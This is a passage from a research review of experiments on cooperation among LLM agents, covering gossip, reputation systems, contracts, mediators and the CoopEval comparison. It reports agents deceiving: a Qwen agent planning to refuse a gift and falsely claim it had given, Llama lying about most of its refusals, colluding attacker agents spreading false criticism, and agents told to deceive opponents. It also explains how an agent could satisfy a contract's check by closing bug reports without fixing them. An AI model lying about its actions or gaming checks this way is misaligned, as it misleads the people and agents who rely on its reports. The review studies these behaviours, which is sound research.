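Zhu and colleagues also tested how well gossip works against dishonest agents. In one attack, an agent always refused to give and never gossiped. The other agents gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals built up, and the reasoning models criticised it more harshly than the chat models did. But gossip only helps agents who meet the defector later, and doesn't make up for what others have already given it.

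In another attack, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The more capable agents checked the public messages against their own experience, gave the false criticism less weight and stopped helping the two attackers. But the regular agents could have earned more than the attackers and still less than they would have without the attack, and the earnings comparison doesn't measure that loss. The attackers also couldn't change their names to escape a bad record.

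The most damaging change was to let donors report on themselves. Recipients could still contradict them:

| Model | Gave, recipients' gossip only | Gave, with self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
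| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues describe their system as robust because most of the models kept cooperating. But three of the eight did not, including Llama, which had been one of the most generous. Llama then gave 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, so if it reported its gifts honestly, it must have lied about nearly every refusal.

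One Qwen agent explained why it planned to refuse and then claim it had given. It expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, but thought others wouldn't know whom to believe in the first round. A self-report makes refusing more tempting if it can cast doubt on the recipient's complaint. The lie didn't benefit Qwen's agents as a group, because they all refused and earned nothing.

Some gossip was false even without an attack. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting. Recipients gained nothing by being accurate. Checking messages against its own experience helps an agent only with partners it has already met, and in a large population most warnings will be about strangers.

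### Choosing partners by reputation

Agents met at random in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, so an agent could respond to a bad partner only by refusing to help. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents avoid bad partners altogether. In their system, RepuNet, 20 agents based on GPT-4o Mini met in pairs. After each meeting, the agents wrote assessments of each other and of themselves, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. They could also gossip about partners who had pleased or disappointed them. A listener who already knew that partner could then end contact with it.

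The researchers used a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for those who joined, and an investment game in which one player could break an agreement to share the proceeds. They removed parts of the system in turn and measured cooperation over the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
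| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip from RepuNet lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about the size of the margins of error. The agents apparently learned most of what they needed from their own meetings. RepuNet is therefore better evidence that remembering and choosing partners helps cooperation than that passing on reputations does. The gossip may also have given little warning about bad partners, because about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive.

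Agents with high scores formed close clusters and cut off those with low scores. Free riders therefore lost access to the best partners, and the agents in the clusters didn't have to give up any of their own payoff to punish them. Agents can't use this remedy when they all share one pot.

Zhu and colleagues object that Ren and colleagues seeded the population with altruists. Some agents began with instructions to put the group first, while others favoured their own gains. The altruists can't have sustained cooperation alone, because cooperation collapsed in the groups without RepuNet, which also had agents with varied preferences. But they may have supplied the first good reputations, much as fixed agents did for Anastassacos and colleagues. A population of purely selfish agents might never form the initial cluster. The same model, GPT-4o Mini, did cooperate under selfish instructions in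 Zhu and colleagues' donation game, but it gave fairly often there even without gossip. Ren and colleagues also ran RepuNet with three other models. A version with no altruists would be a useful addition.

### Judging others and being recorded

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separately measured how models respond to a partner's record and to being recorded. They tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in single-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers, showing each model the stranger's recent choices and a public score from −5 to 5. In half of the trials, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

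| Models | Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | Extra cooperation when recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 53 points | 12 points |
| Two instruction-tuned models | 37 points | 4 points |

Both groups responded much more strongly to a partner's record than to having their own actions recorded. Defecting earned more against any partner in a single round, so a partner's high score gave the models no financial reason to cooperate. The models seem to have followed a norm of treating good partners well.

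Being recorded may have had a small effect partly because the model was playing only one round and had no later earnings to protect, even though the prompt mentioned future opponents. However, the much newer models in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* hardly responded to publicity either.

Agents in Zhu and colleagues' game had future rewards to protect, and some apparently gave for that reason. DeepSeek in reasoning mode gave less when future rewards were worth less, which an agent that only reacted to others' records would have had little reason to do. Its explanations also mentioned the donations it would lose if it got a bad reputation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at almost the same rate as DeepSeek when there was gossip, but its constant giving shows no such concern.

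The smaller reasoning models may have been short-sighted. In a separate test with 30 rounds against the same partner, Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff of the current round and ignored how its choice would affect later ones. Jung and colleagues added one sentence saying that the best choice for a single round might not give the highest total. This widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same sentence didn't help Llama 3.1 8B. A similar reminder might lead some models to give more weight to their own records, but only if they expect to play again.

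When nobody would see their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a perfect reputation score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. A partner with a perfect score is the most likely to cooperate, which makes it the safest to exploit. If some interactions leave no record, publishing reputations can help agents choose whom to exploit.

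## Contracts and mediators

Reputation gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if others will learn what it did and respond. Contracts and mediators can also work between strangers who meet once and leave no record, because an enforcer either changes the agents' payoffs after they act or acts on their behalf.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which you earn these amounts:

| You | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
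|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

### A contract

Now suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2:

| You | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
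| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so neither player has to trust the other. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

If both players comply, neither pays the other. In the four-player public goods game, a contract could charge a player just over 0.6 tokens for each token withheld and give the payment to the other players. This creates the same incentive as a bonus of that size for each token contributed, but costs nothing if everyone contributes. If someone breaks the contract, the payment only moves tokens between players, whereas a fine destroys them.

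Players still have to sign the contract. With two players this is easy, because signing raises each player's earnings from 1 to 2. In the four-player game, three players who sign and contribute earn 24 tokens each, while a fourth who stays out earns 44, so everyone would like to be the one who stays out. The contract could be written to take effect only if all four sign, but if one refused, the other three would be tempted to go ahead anyway, because they would each earn 24 tokens instead of the 20 they would earn without a contract.

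### A mediator

A mediator is a third party with a published rule that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it. Suppose its rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone:

| You | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

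Delegating to the mediator earns as much as defecting if the other player acts alone, and 1 more if the other player also delegates. It always earns more than cooperating without the mediator.

The incentive is weaker than under the signed contract because, if you expect the other player to defect, you earn 1 whether you delegate or defect. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can both support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. They also prove that universal defection remains an equilibrium. This applies to contracts too if players must first approve them, because your approval makes no difference when the other player refuses.

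Monderer and Tennenholtz developed much of the theory of mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), focusing mainly on arrangements that no group of players could gain by leaving together. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) draws on two of Monderer and Tennenholtz's results. First, players need only choose whether to delegate, because more elaborate messages to the mediator can't support any additional equilibria. Second, in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff with everyone willing to delegate.

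Mediators often encourage agents to delegate by having those who delegate punish those who don't. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, point out that this tends to harm everyone. Their mediator instead tries to improve outcomes for the agents who delegate without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased total payoffs in randomly generated games, a restaurant recommendation game and a social dilemma with learning agents. When the mediator had a wrong model of what the agents wanted, total payoffs fell gradually to the level without a mediator.

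### When players write their own promises

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who harm or benefit each other can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining is free. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff, and the other player gains 2. Both would therefore be better off if the other player paid between 1 and 2 units for that cooperation.

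In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published 2005), Jackson and Wilkie found that this reasoning can fail when both players can make binding promises. In their main example, two players earn 2 each if both contribute to a public good and 0 each if neither does. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gains 4. Suppose Ann promises Ben slightly more than 1 if he contributes. Ben will then contribute even if Ann doesn't, so Ann can contribute nothing and earn almost 3. Ben could do the same to Ann. Each would rather pay for the other's contribution and make none than earn 2 when both contribute, so no pair of promises reliably gets both to contribute.

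The same trick doesn't benefit Ann in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. She would have to pay Ben at least 1 to cooperate while she defected, leaving her with at most 2, which she already earns from mutual cooperation. By Jackson and Wilkie's test, promises can support cooperation here. For example, each player could promise to pay the other 1 after defecting against a cooperator, which removes the gain from doing so. But this game is right on the boundary, and if defecting against a cooperator gave 3.5 instead of 3, the trick would earn Ann up to 2.5 and promises could no longer support cooperation. Whether one-sided promises can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the payoffs, although Tewolde and colleagues describe the result as ruling it out.

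With three or more players, promises are more useful because they can work like a deposit. Suppose Ann promises to pay 100 to each of two other players if she defects. To cancel her promise, one of them would have to offer her 200 after receiving only 100. Jackson and Wilkie show that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party who holds deposits. But if all the players except one can act together, they can still cancel that player's promise.

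The timing of promises may also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* found that alternating offers preserve more efficient equilibria than simultaneous ones, though Jackson and Wilkie had earlier expected taking turns to change little.

In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) try to prevent players from manipulating each other with large promises. In one example, a version of Chicken, two drivers approach each other and can swerve or go straight. The total payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens. The first driver will then certainly go straight, because swerving would be too expensive, and this forces the second to swerve. The first driver earns 2 and never has to pay the 20, while the second earns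 nothing.

Their solution is to limit how much players can promise in each round. The promises are binding, and players continue to the next round only if everyone agrees. In another example, two players earn 0 each if both choose A. If both choose B, one earns 10 and the other loses 3, so the winner needs to compensate the loser. With a limit of 1 per round, the winner promises the loser 1 in each of six rounds, which brings their payoffs from B to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, they stop making promises and both choose A.

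The limit makes this threat credible because no single round of promises can change the game enough to stop A from being an equilibrium. A player who departs from the plan therefore gets 0. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the method can achieve the highest total payoff, divided in any way that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Players still have to agree on a division.

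### Contracts between learning agents

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions set in advance. They prove that if agents can see the whole state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximises total reward. Even when agents can see only part of the state, a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward.

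In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract can rule out bad equilibria. Suppose one player proposes a contract and the other can only accept or refuse. The proposer could offer mutual cooperation, enforced by a large penalty for defecting, in return for a fee of 0.9. The other player would earn 1.1 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so accepting is better. The proposer would earn 2.9, which gives it an incentive to offer an efficient contract. But the split is very unequal, and Tewolde and colleagues also note this weakness in contracts of this kind.

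Learning agents struggle to learn a contract's value. Early in training they play badly with or without one, so they may learn to refuse a good contract before they have learned to benefit from it. Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many reward functions. Each contract creates a different reward function, so agents can learn to play under a range of contracts. They tested the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, and concluded that contracts mitigate the dilemmas.

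Ivanov and colleagues point out an important limit of an earlier version of this work. Its researchers had decided in advance which actions would trigger a payment, so the agents learned only how much to pay and didn't have to work out which behaviour the contract should cover.

Later work has examined how large a contract's payments must be and how contracts affect learning. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal pays learning agents to follow its plan and adds small extra payments to discourage deviations. The method maximised total welfare in sequential social dilemmas with little change to the agents' own rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calculates the smallest exchange of reward that resolves a dilemma, which would help a designer keep transfers low when they are costly.

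Large transfers can also slow learning. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested contracts that taxed the apple harvest to pay for cleaning in Clean-up, a version of the river-cleaning game. When the tax was high, agents needed more training to reach a stable result, because harvesters kept less of the reward they learned from. Recruiting more agents seemed to make the best strategy harder to learn.

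### Mediators that learn

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents almost always defected without the mediator, but delegated to it about 96% of the time when it was available. The mediator learned to cooperate in about 98% of cases when both agents delegated and in at most 1% when only one did, which is close to the rule in the example above.

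With three agents, this rule can fail to get everyone to delegate. Suppose each agent can contribute 1 unit to a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. If all three delegate and contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, each of them gains 1/3, while the one who stays out gains 4/3. A mediator that maximises the total for those who delegate will still contribute for both agents when only two delegate, so the third does better by staying out.

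The mediator can prevent free riding by contributing only 75% of the time when two agents delegate. The agent who stays out then gains 1 on average, the same as by joining, but the two who delegate gain only 0.25 each.

To find such rules, the researchers trained the mediator to predict what each agent would earn inside and outside the group that delegates. They added two constraints to the mediator's goal of maximising the group's total reward: agents that delegate should earn at least as much as they would by staying out, and agents that stay out should earn no more than they would by joining. Whenever the mediator violated a constraint, the training method gave that constraint more weight.

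The table shows average reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator without constraints | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Mediator with constraints | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

In the larger games, with ten and 25 agents, each contribution returned only 0.2 to each agent, so contributing benefited the agents who delegated only if there were at least six of them. Without the constraints, fewer than two agents delegated on average in the ten-agent game and about three in the 25-agent game, so the mediator hardly ever contributed.

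Longer commitments also helped. In a ten-turn version with three agents, contributions earned returns that agents could reinvest. When agents could leave the mediator after each turn, reward was 0.145 without the constraints and 0.478 with them. When agents had to delegate for the whole game, it was 0.963 without the constraints and 0.986 with them. This is because staying out benefits an agent only in the short run. In the first turn, an agent ends up with 1.67 units if it stays out and 1.5 if it joins. Over ten turns, it ends up with about 16 units if it stays out and about 58 if it joins, because the pot grows much faster with three contributors.

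A mediator that maximizes only the total payoff can also leave one agent worse off than if it had not delegated. In another game, the second agent could give up its entire payoff to raise the first agent's to 5. This gave a total of 5, compared with 4 from mutual cooperation, so the unconstrained mediator usually chose it. The second agent learned not to delegate, because it could earn 1 by defecting. With the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both agents almost always delegated. By those figures, the first agent earned about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, only slightly more than it could earn by defecting.

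All these games were simple enough for the researchers to work out the best solution in advance. They left more complex environments and comparisons with other methods to later work.

### What enforcement presupposes

A contract works only if the enforcer can verify what each player did. A mediator avoids much of this problem because it acts for the players, but players who delegate to it must be unable to act on their own anyway. Ivanov and colleagues guarantee this by running the mediator centrally, and suggest that cryptography might offer an alternative.

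Unlike mediators, contracts also need payoffs that players can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which can't be fully transferred because it would be worth less to anyone else. Simulated contracts can move reward directly from one agent to another, but agents with different owners would probably have to use money. Having to pay would then deter an agent only if it cared about its owner's money.

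The enforcer also has to be honest. Under the contract above, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 and owes 2. If the enforcer accepts a bribe of less than 1 to overlook the defection, that player keeps more than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. Even an honest enforcer could charge each player almost 1 if it had no competitors, since the contract raises each player's earnings from 1 to 2. A player may also be able to extract fees from others through binding contracts, according to research cited in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024).

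Finally, the terms have to cover what players can actually do. Suppose two firms share a software library, and cooperating means fixing its bugs. Their contract makes a firm pay the other 2 if it leaves its bug reports open. A firm can also close the reports without fixing anything, which takes no effort:

| Your firm | Other firm fixes bugs | Other firm closes reports without fixing |
|---|---|---|
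| Fixes bugs | 2 | 0 |
| Closes reports without fixing | 3 | 1 |
| Leaves reports open | 1 | −1 |

The first two rows are the original prisoner's dilemma. Both firms will close their reports without fixing the bugs and earn 1 each. They will owe no penalty because they have technically met the contract's terms. A learning agent would tend to find this loophole by trial and error, since it earns 1 more by using it. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because neither firm ever has to pay it. The firms would need a better test of whether a bug had been fixed, and that test might also have loopholes.

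### Commitment by readable code

Agents can also commit themselves by showing each other the programs that will choose their actions. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This works like the mediator's rule, except that players submit the same program instead of delegating.

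Requiring identical text is fragile, because two programs that behave the same way can differ in a variable name. Programs can instead try to analyse each other's behaviour, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), this was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. However, an agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to predict how a program will respond to the agent's own code, which is harder.

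The researchers also had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten-round game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent, but didn't do much better than their opponents overall.

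Reading code may not have sustained the cooperation. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies that respond to the opponent's previous moves, which can sustain cooperation without access to code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics, the model of selection by earnings, to see which agents would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over.

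Readable code also depends on enforcement, because someone has to guarantee that the program an agent shows is the one that will run. A language model's own decision process is too opaque for another agent to read, so the model has to hand its decision over to a program that it can't override during the game.

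## The levers compared on the same agents

The earlier experiments tested different levers on different models in different games, so comparing their results can't show which lever works best. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare the levers directly. Researchers usually have to design a reinforcement-learning agent for one particular lever, but a language model can read the rules of any lever, so the same six models could play under each one.

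### Four games and six models

Two of the games are familiar: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a public goods game with a return of 0.5, in which three players each give everything or nothing.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both earn it. If not, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Two players who both name 5 earn 5 each, but naming 4 against a 5 earns 6. If the other player names 4, naming 3 earns more than naming 4, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.

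In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put in more money while a partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each earns 10. If the partner keeps everything, the partner earns 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor who expects this won't invest, and both then earn 4.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Together they made over 50,000 decisions. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral names such as A0 and A1.

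Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, the chance was the same but partners changed every round. Agents could see the last three rounds. In one version of reputation, they saw only their partner's own recent rounds, and in a fuller version they also saw the records of the agents that partner had met. With contracts and mediators, agents played a single round after agreeing on the terms.

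The table puts average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The figures for each game are calculated from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Lever | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
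| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The order of the averages doesn't hold in every game. Repetition did better than contracts and mediators in the trust game. Contracts' lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game, the only one with three players. Across the three two-player games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediators 0.77.

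### Why such a wide spread is surprising

In theory, all these levers can sustain cooperation. The theorem that covers contracts and mediators also covers repetition and the fuller form of reputation, if another round is likely enough. A weaker result applies to the simpler form of reputation, and to repetition and reputation when agents see only a limited history. In those cases, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it may depend on a threat that no agent would want to carry out.

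In all four games, the chance of another round was high enough for the expected loss from punishment to exceed the gain from defecting. In the trust game, a partner who keeps everything gains 10 points once and then loses 6 in every later round in which the investor refuses to invest. Even if the punishment lasts only three rounds, the expected loss is 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 11.7 points. The same calculation gives a gain of 1 and a loss of nearly 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and a gain of 1 and a loss of nearly 6 in the traveller's dilemma.

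Repetition worked better in the trust game than in the traveller's dilemma, although it should have worked worst in the trust game and best in the traveller's dilemma if incentives alone explained the results. The trust game may have been easier because investing is the investor's best choice if the partner is going to share, so the investor has no temptation to resist.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible under each lever, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. The levers differ in how much an agent has to assume about other agents. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating is an agent's better choice whatever the others do. With a good mediator, an agent usually loses nothing by delegating. Under repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to cooperate in return, and under reputation it has to expect strangers to look at its record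 and respond in the right way.

The agents' explanations fit this account. GPT-5.2 classified 58% of the explanations given under reputation as expressing uncertainty about other players' intentions, a higher rate than under any other lever.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt as a check. In this game, cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too. Average payoffs rose from 3.7 points without a lever to 4.9 or 5.0 with reputation, out of a possible 5. Agents could evidently use records to coordinate, but records did much less to stop them from defecting when defecting earned more points.

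### Agreeing on the terms

Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group then voted. Agents could approve as many proposals as they liked, and a random draw settled ties. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

This procedure needs only one good proposal, and groups usually had one. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract at even higher rates. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. The trust game was harder because its two players have different payoffs. Claude's contracts succeeded there 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' contracts.

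Mediators gave weaker models more chances to make mistakes. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was a good one. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best choice and then picked an action partly at random to "stay unpredictable". In the stag hunt, both models did worse with contracts than with any other lever.

### When more history didn't help

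Reputation often failed from the first round. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected first under repetition. An agent that starts this way gives its next partner a reason to defect too.

Agents responded to bad records much more than to good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. A good record therefore brought little benefit, so agents had little reason to earn one.

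The fuller records lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though in principle they should help agents tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt more than it helped. However, most of the drop comes from the trust game. When they varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller records did better both with two rounds of history and with a 90% chance of another round. Extra history may confuse these models, but it doesn't hurt in every setting.

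Cooperation under reputation also tended to fall as another round became more likely, even though agents should then have more reason to cooperate. With the simpler records, the score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70%, 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%. The scoring may explain part of this drop. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, in line with the stated chance of reaching them. The first round made up about 30% of the score at 70%, but only 10% to 13% at 90%. If agents cooperated most at the start, when nobody had a record, the score would fall as the chance rose even if their behaviour stayed the same.

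### What selection did

The averages treat all six models as equally common, but users would probably switch to whichever model earned more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, starting each model with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, they calculated what each model would earn against the current mix and increased the share of those that earned more. At their rate, if a model earned half a point more than a rival, its share would grow by about 5% per step relative to the rival's.

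| Lever | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a lever, models that cooperate lose points to those that defect, so selection removes them. A lever shifts the losses to models that can't keep cooperation going. This effect is clearest with repetition in the public goods game, where one unreliable player can spoil cooperation for the other two. The score there rose from 0.33 to 0.99 as the less reliable models became rare.

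Early earnings were a poor predictor of which models would last. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned the most at the start, averaging 1.78 points a game, compared with the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude averaged only 0.85, although with a very large margin of error. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice to defectors. Its earnings usually recovered as the models that occasionally defected became rarer. In one plotted simulation, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest.

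A score of 1 after selection means that the surviving population cooperates, not that all six models learned to. Under mediators, for example, GPT-4o still earned only 0.25 against the final population. Selection also chose only among the six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new agent designed to exploit the cooperators. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's earnings there depend on a sequence of partners rather than a single match-up.

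### Why gossip did better elsewhere

These weak results for reputation seem to contradict the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which every model gave at least 60% of the time when recipients could gossip. The two scales are comparable because a score of 0.41 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma means agents cooperated 41% of the time.

The most important difference is probably what agents learned about each other. Zhu and colleagues' agents read messages that praised or criticised a donor. CoopEval's agents saw lists of actions labelled A0 and A1, with the points each player had earned. They had to decide for themselves what counted as good behaviour, without knowing whether the others would decide the same way. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with unexplained digits, several models gave far less often.

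The groups also differed: Zhu and colleagues used nine copies of one model, which are likely to judge a record in similar ways, while CoopEval mixed six models, including two that often played badly. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because repetition still scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma with the same six models. But it may lower scores more under reputation, where one agent's defection can affect how several others treat each other.

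Cooperation also produced more benefit in the donation game, where the donor gave up 1 unit and the recipient gained 5, than in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperator gives up 1 and the partner gains 2. A model that is unsure whether others will reward it therefore has more reason to risk cooperating in the donation game. The choice of game matters, since the simpler records scored 0.67 in the trust game and only 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma.

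Prompts may account for some of the rest. Zhu and colleagues advised agents on how to check for an equilibrium, and at least one model relied heavily on that advice. Their prompts also warned agents that others would learn what they did. CoopEval's prompts included a similar warning, so a warning alone doesn't seem to be enough.

To settle the question, researchers would have to change one feature at a time. They could add a short written judgement to each record in CoopEval, or give Zhu and colleagues' agents bare records instead of messages. Until then, the two experiments suggest that agents can use a reputation system if they all know what its records mean, and that a plain history of actions is a poor substitute.

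### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Li and Shirado found that reasoning models gave less than other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found more free riding among reasoning models. In CoopEval, almost all the models defected without a lever, whether or not they reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

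The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash allow a cleaner test because they are the same model with reasoning on or off. The table compares their scores with those of GPT-4o, the oldest model. An agent's score can fall below 0 when others exploit it and can exceed 1 when it collects payments under a contract.

| Lever | Gemini with reasoning | Gemini without reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
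| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Mediators | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

Reasoning made little difference to Gemini, but in Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o gave much less when it was made to reason. The two findings are compatible if reasoning mainly weakens a habit of giving, because Gemini showed no such habit when the prompt told it to maximise its points.

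GPT-4o did cooperate out of habit. Without a lever, it still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free rode about 80% of the time. Yet it earned less than the newer models under repetition, mediators and contracts. Cooperating out of habit is therefore a separate ability from cooperating because it pays. GPT-4o Mini showed the same habit in Zhu and colleagues' donation game.

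More capable models seem to cooperate less when cooperating loses them points with nothing in return, at least when their instructions are selfish. They cooperate more than GPT-4o once a lever makes cooperation worthwhile. They are therefore better suited to well-designed institutions, but may defect wherever an institution has a gap. In CoopEval, they most often justified their choices by their own payoff and equilibrium play, and almost never mentioned following a social norm.

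### When helping costs nothing

Incentives can't explain every failure to cooperate. In an experiment by Yadav and colleagues, ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. The agents were told to maximise group revenue, so an obedient agent had good reason to help. Even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse, because sharing information cost nothing.

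The researchers then had software take over one half of the exchange. It either requested everything the agents needed, which left them to decide whether to share, or answered every request on their behalf. The figures are percentages of what a program playing perfectly achieved:

| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
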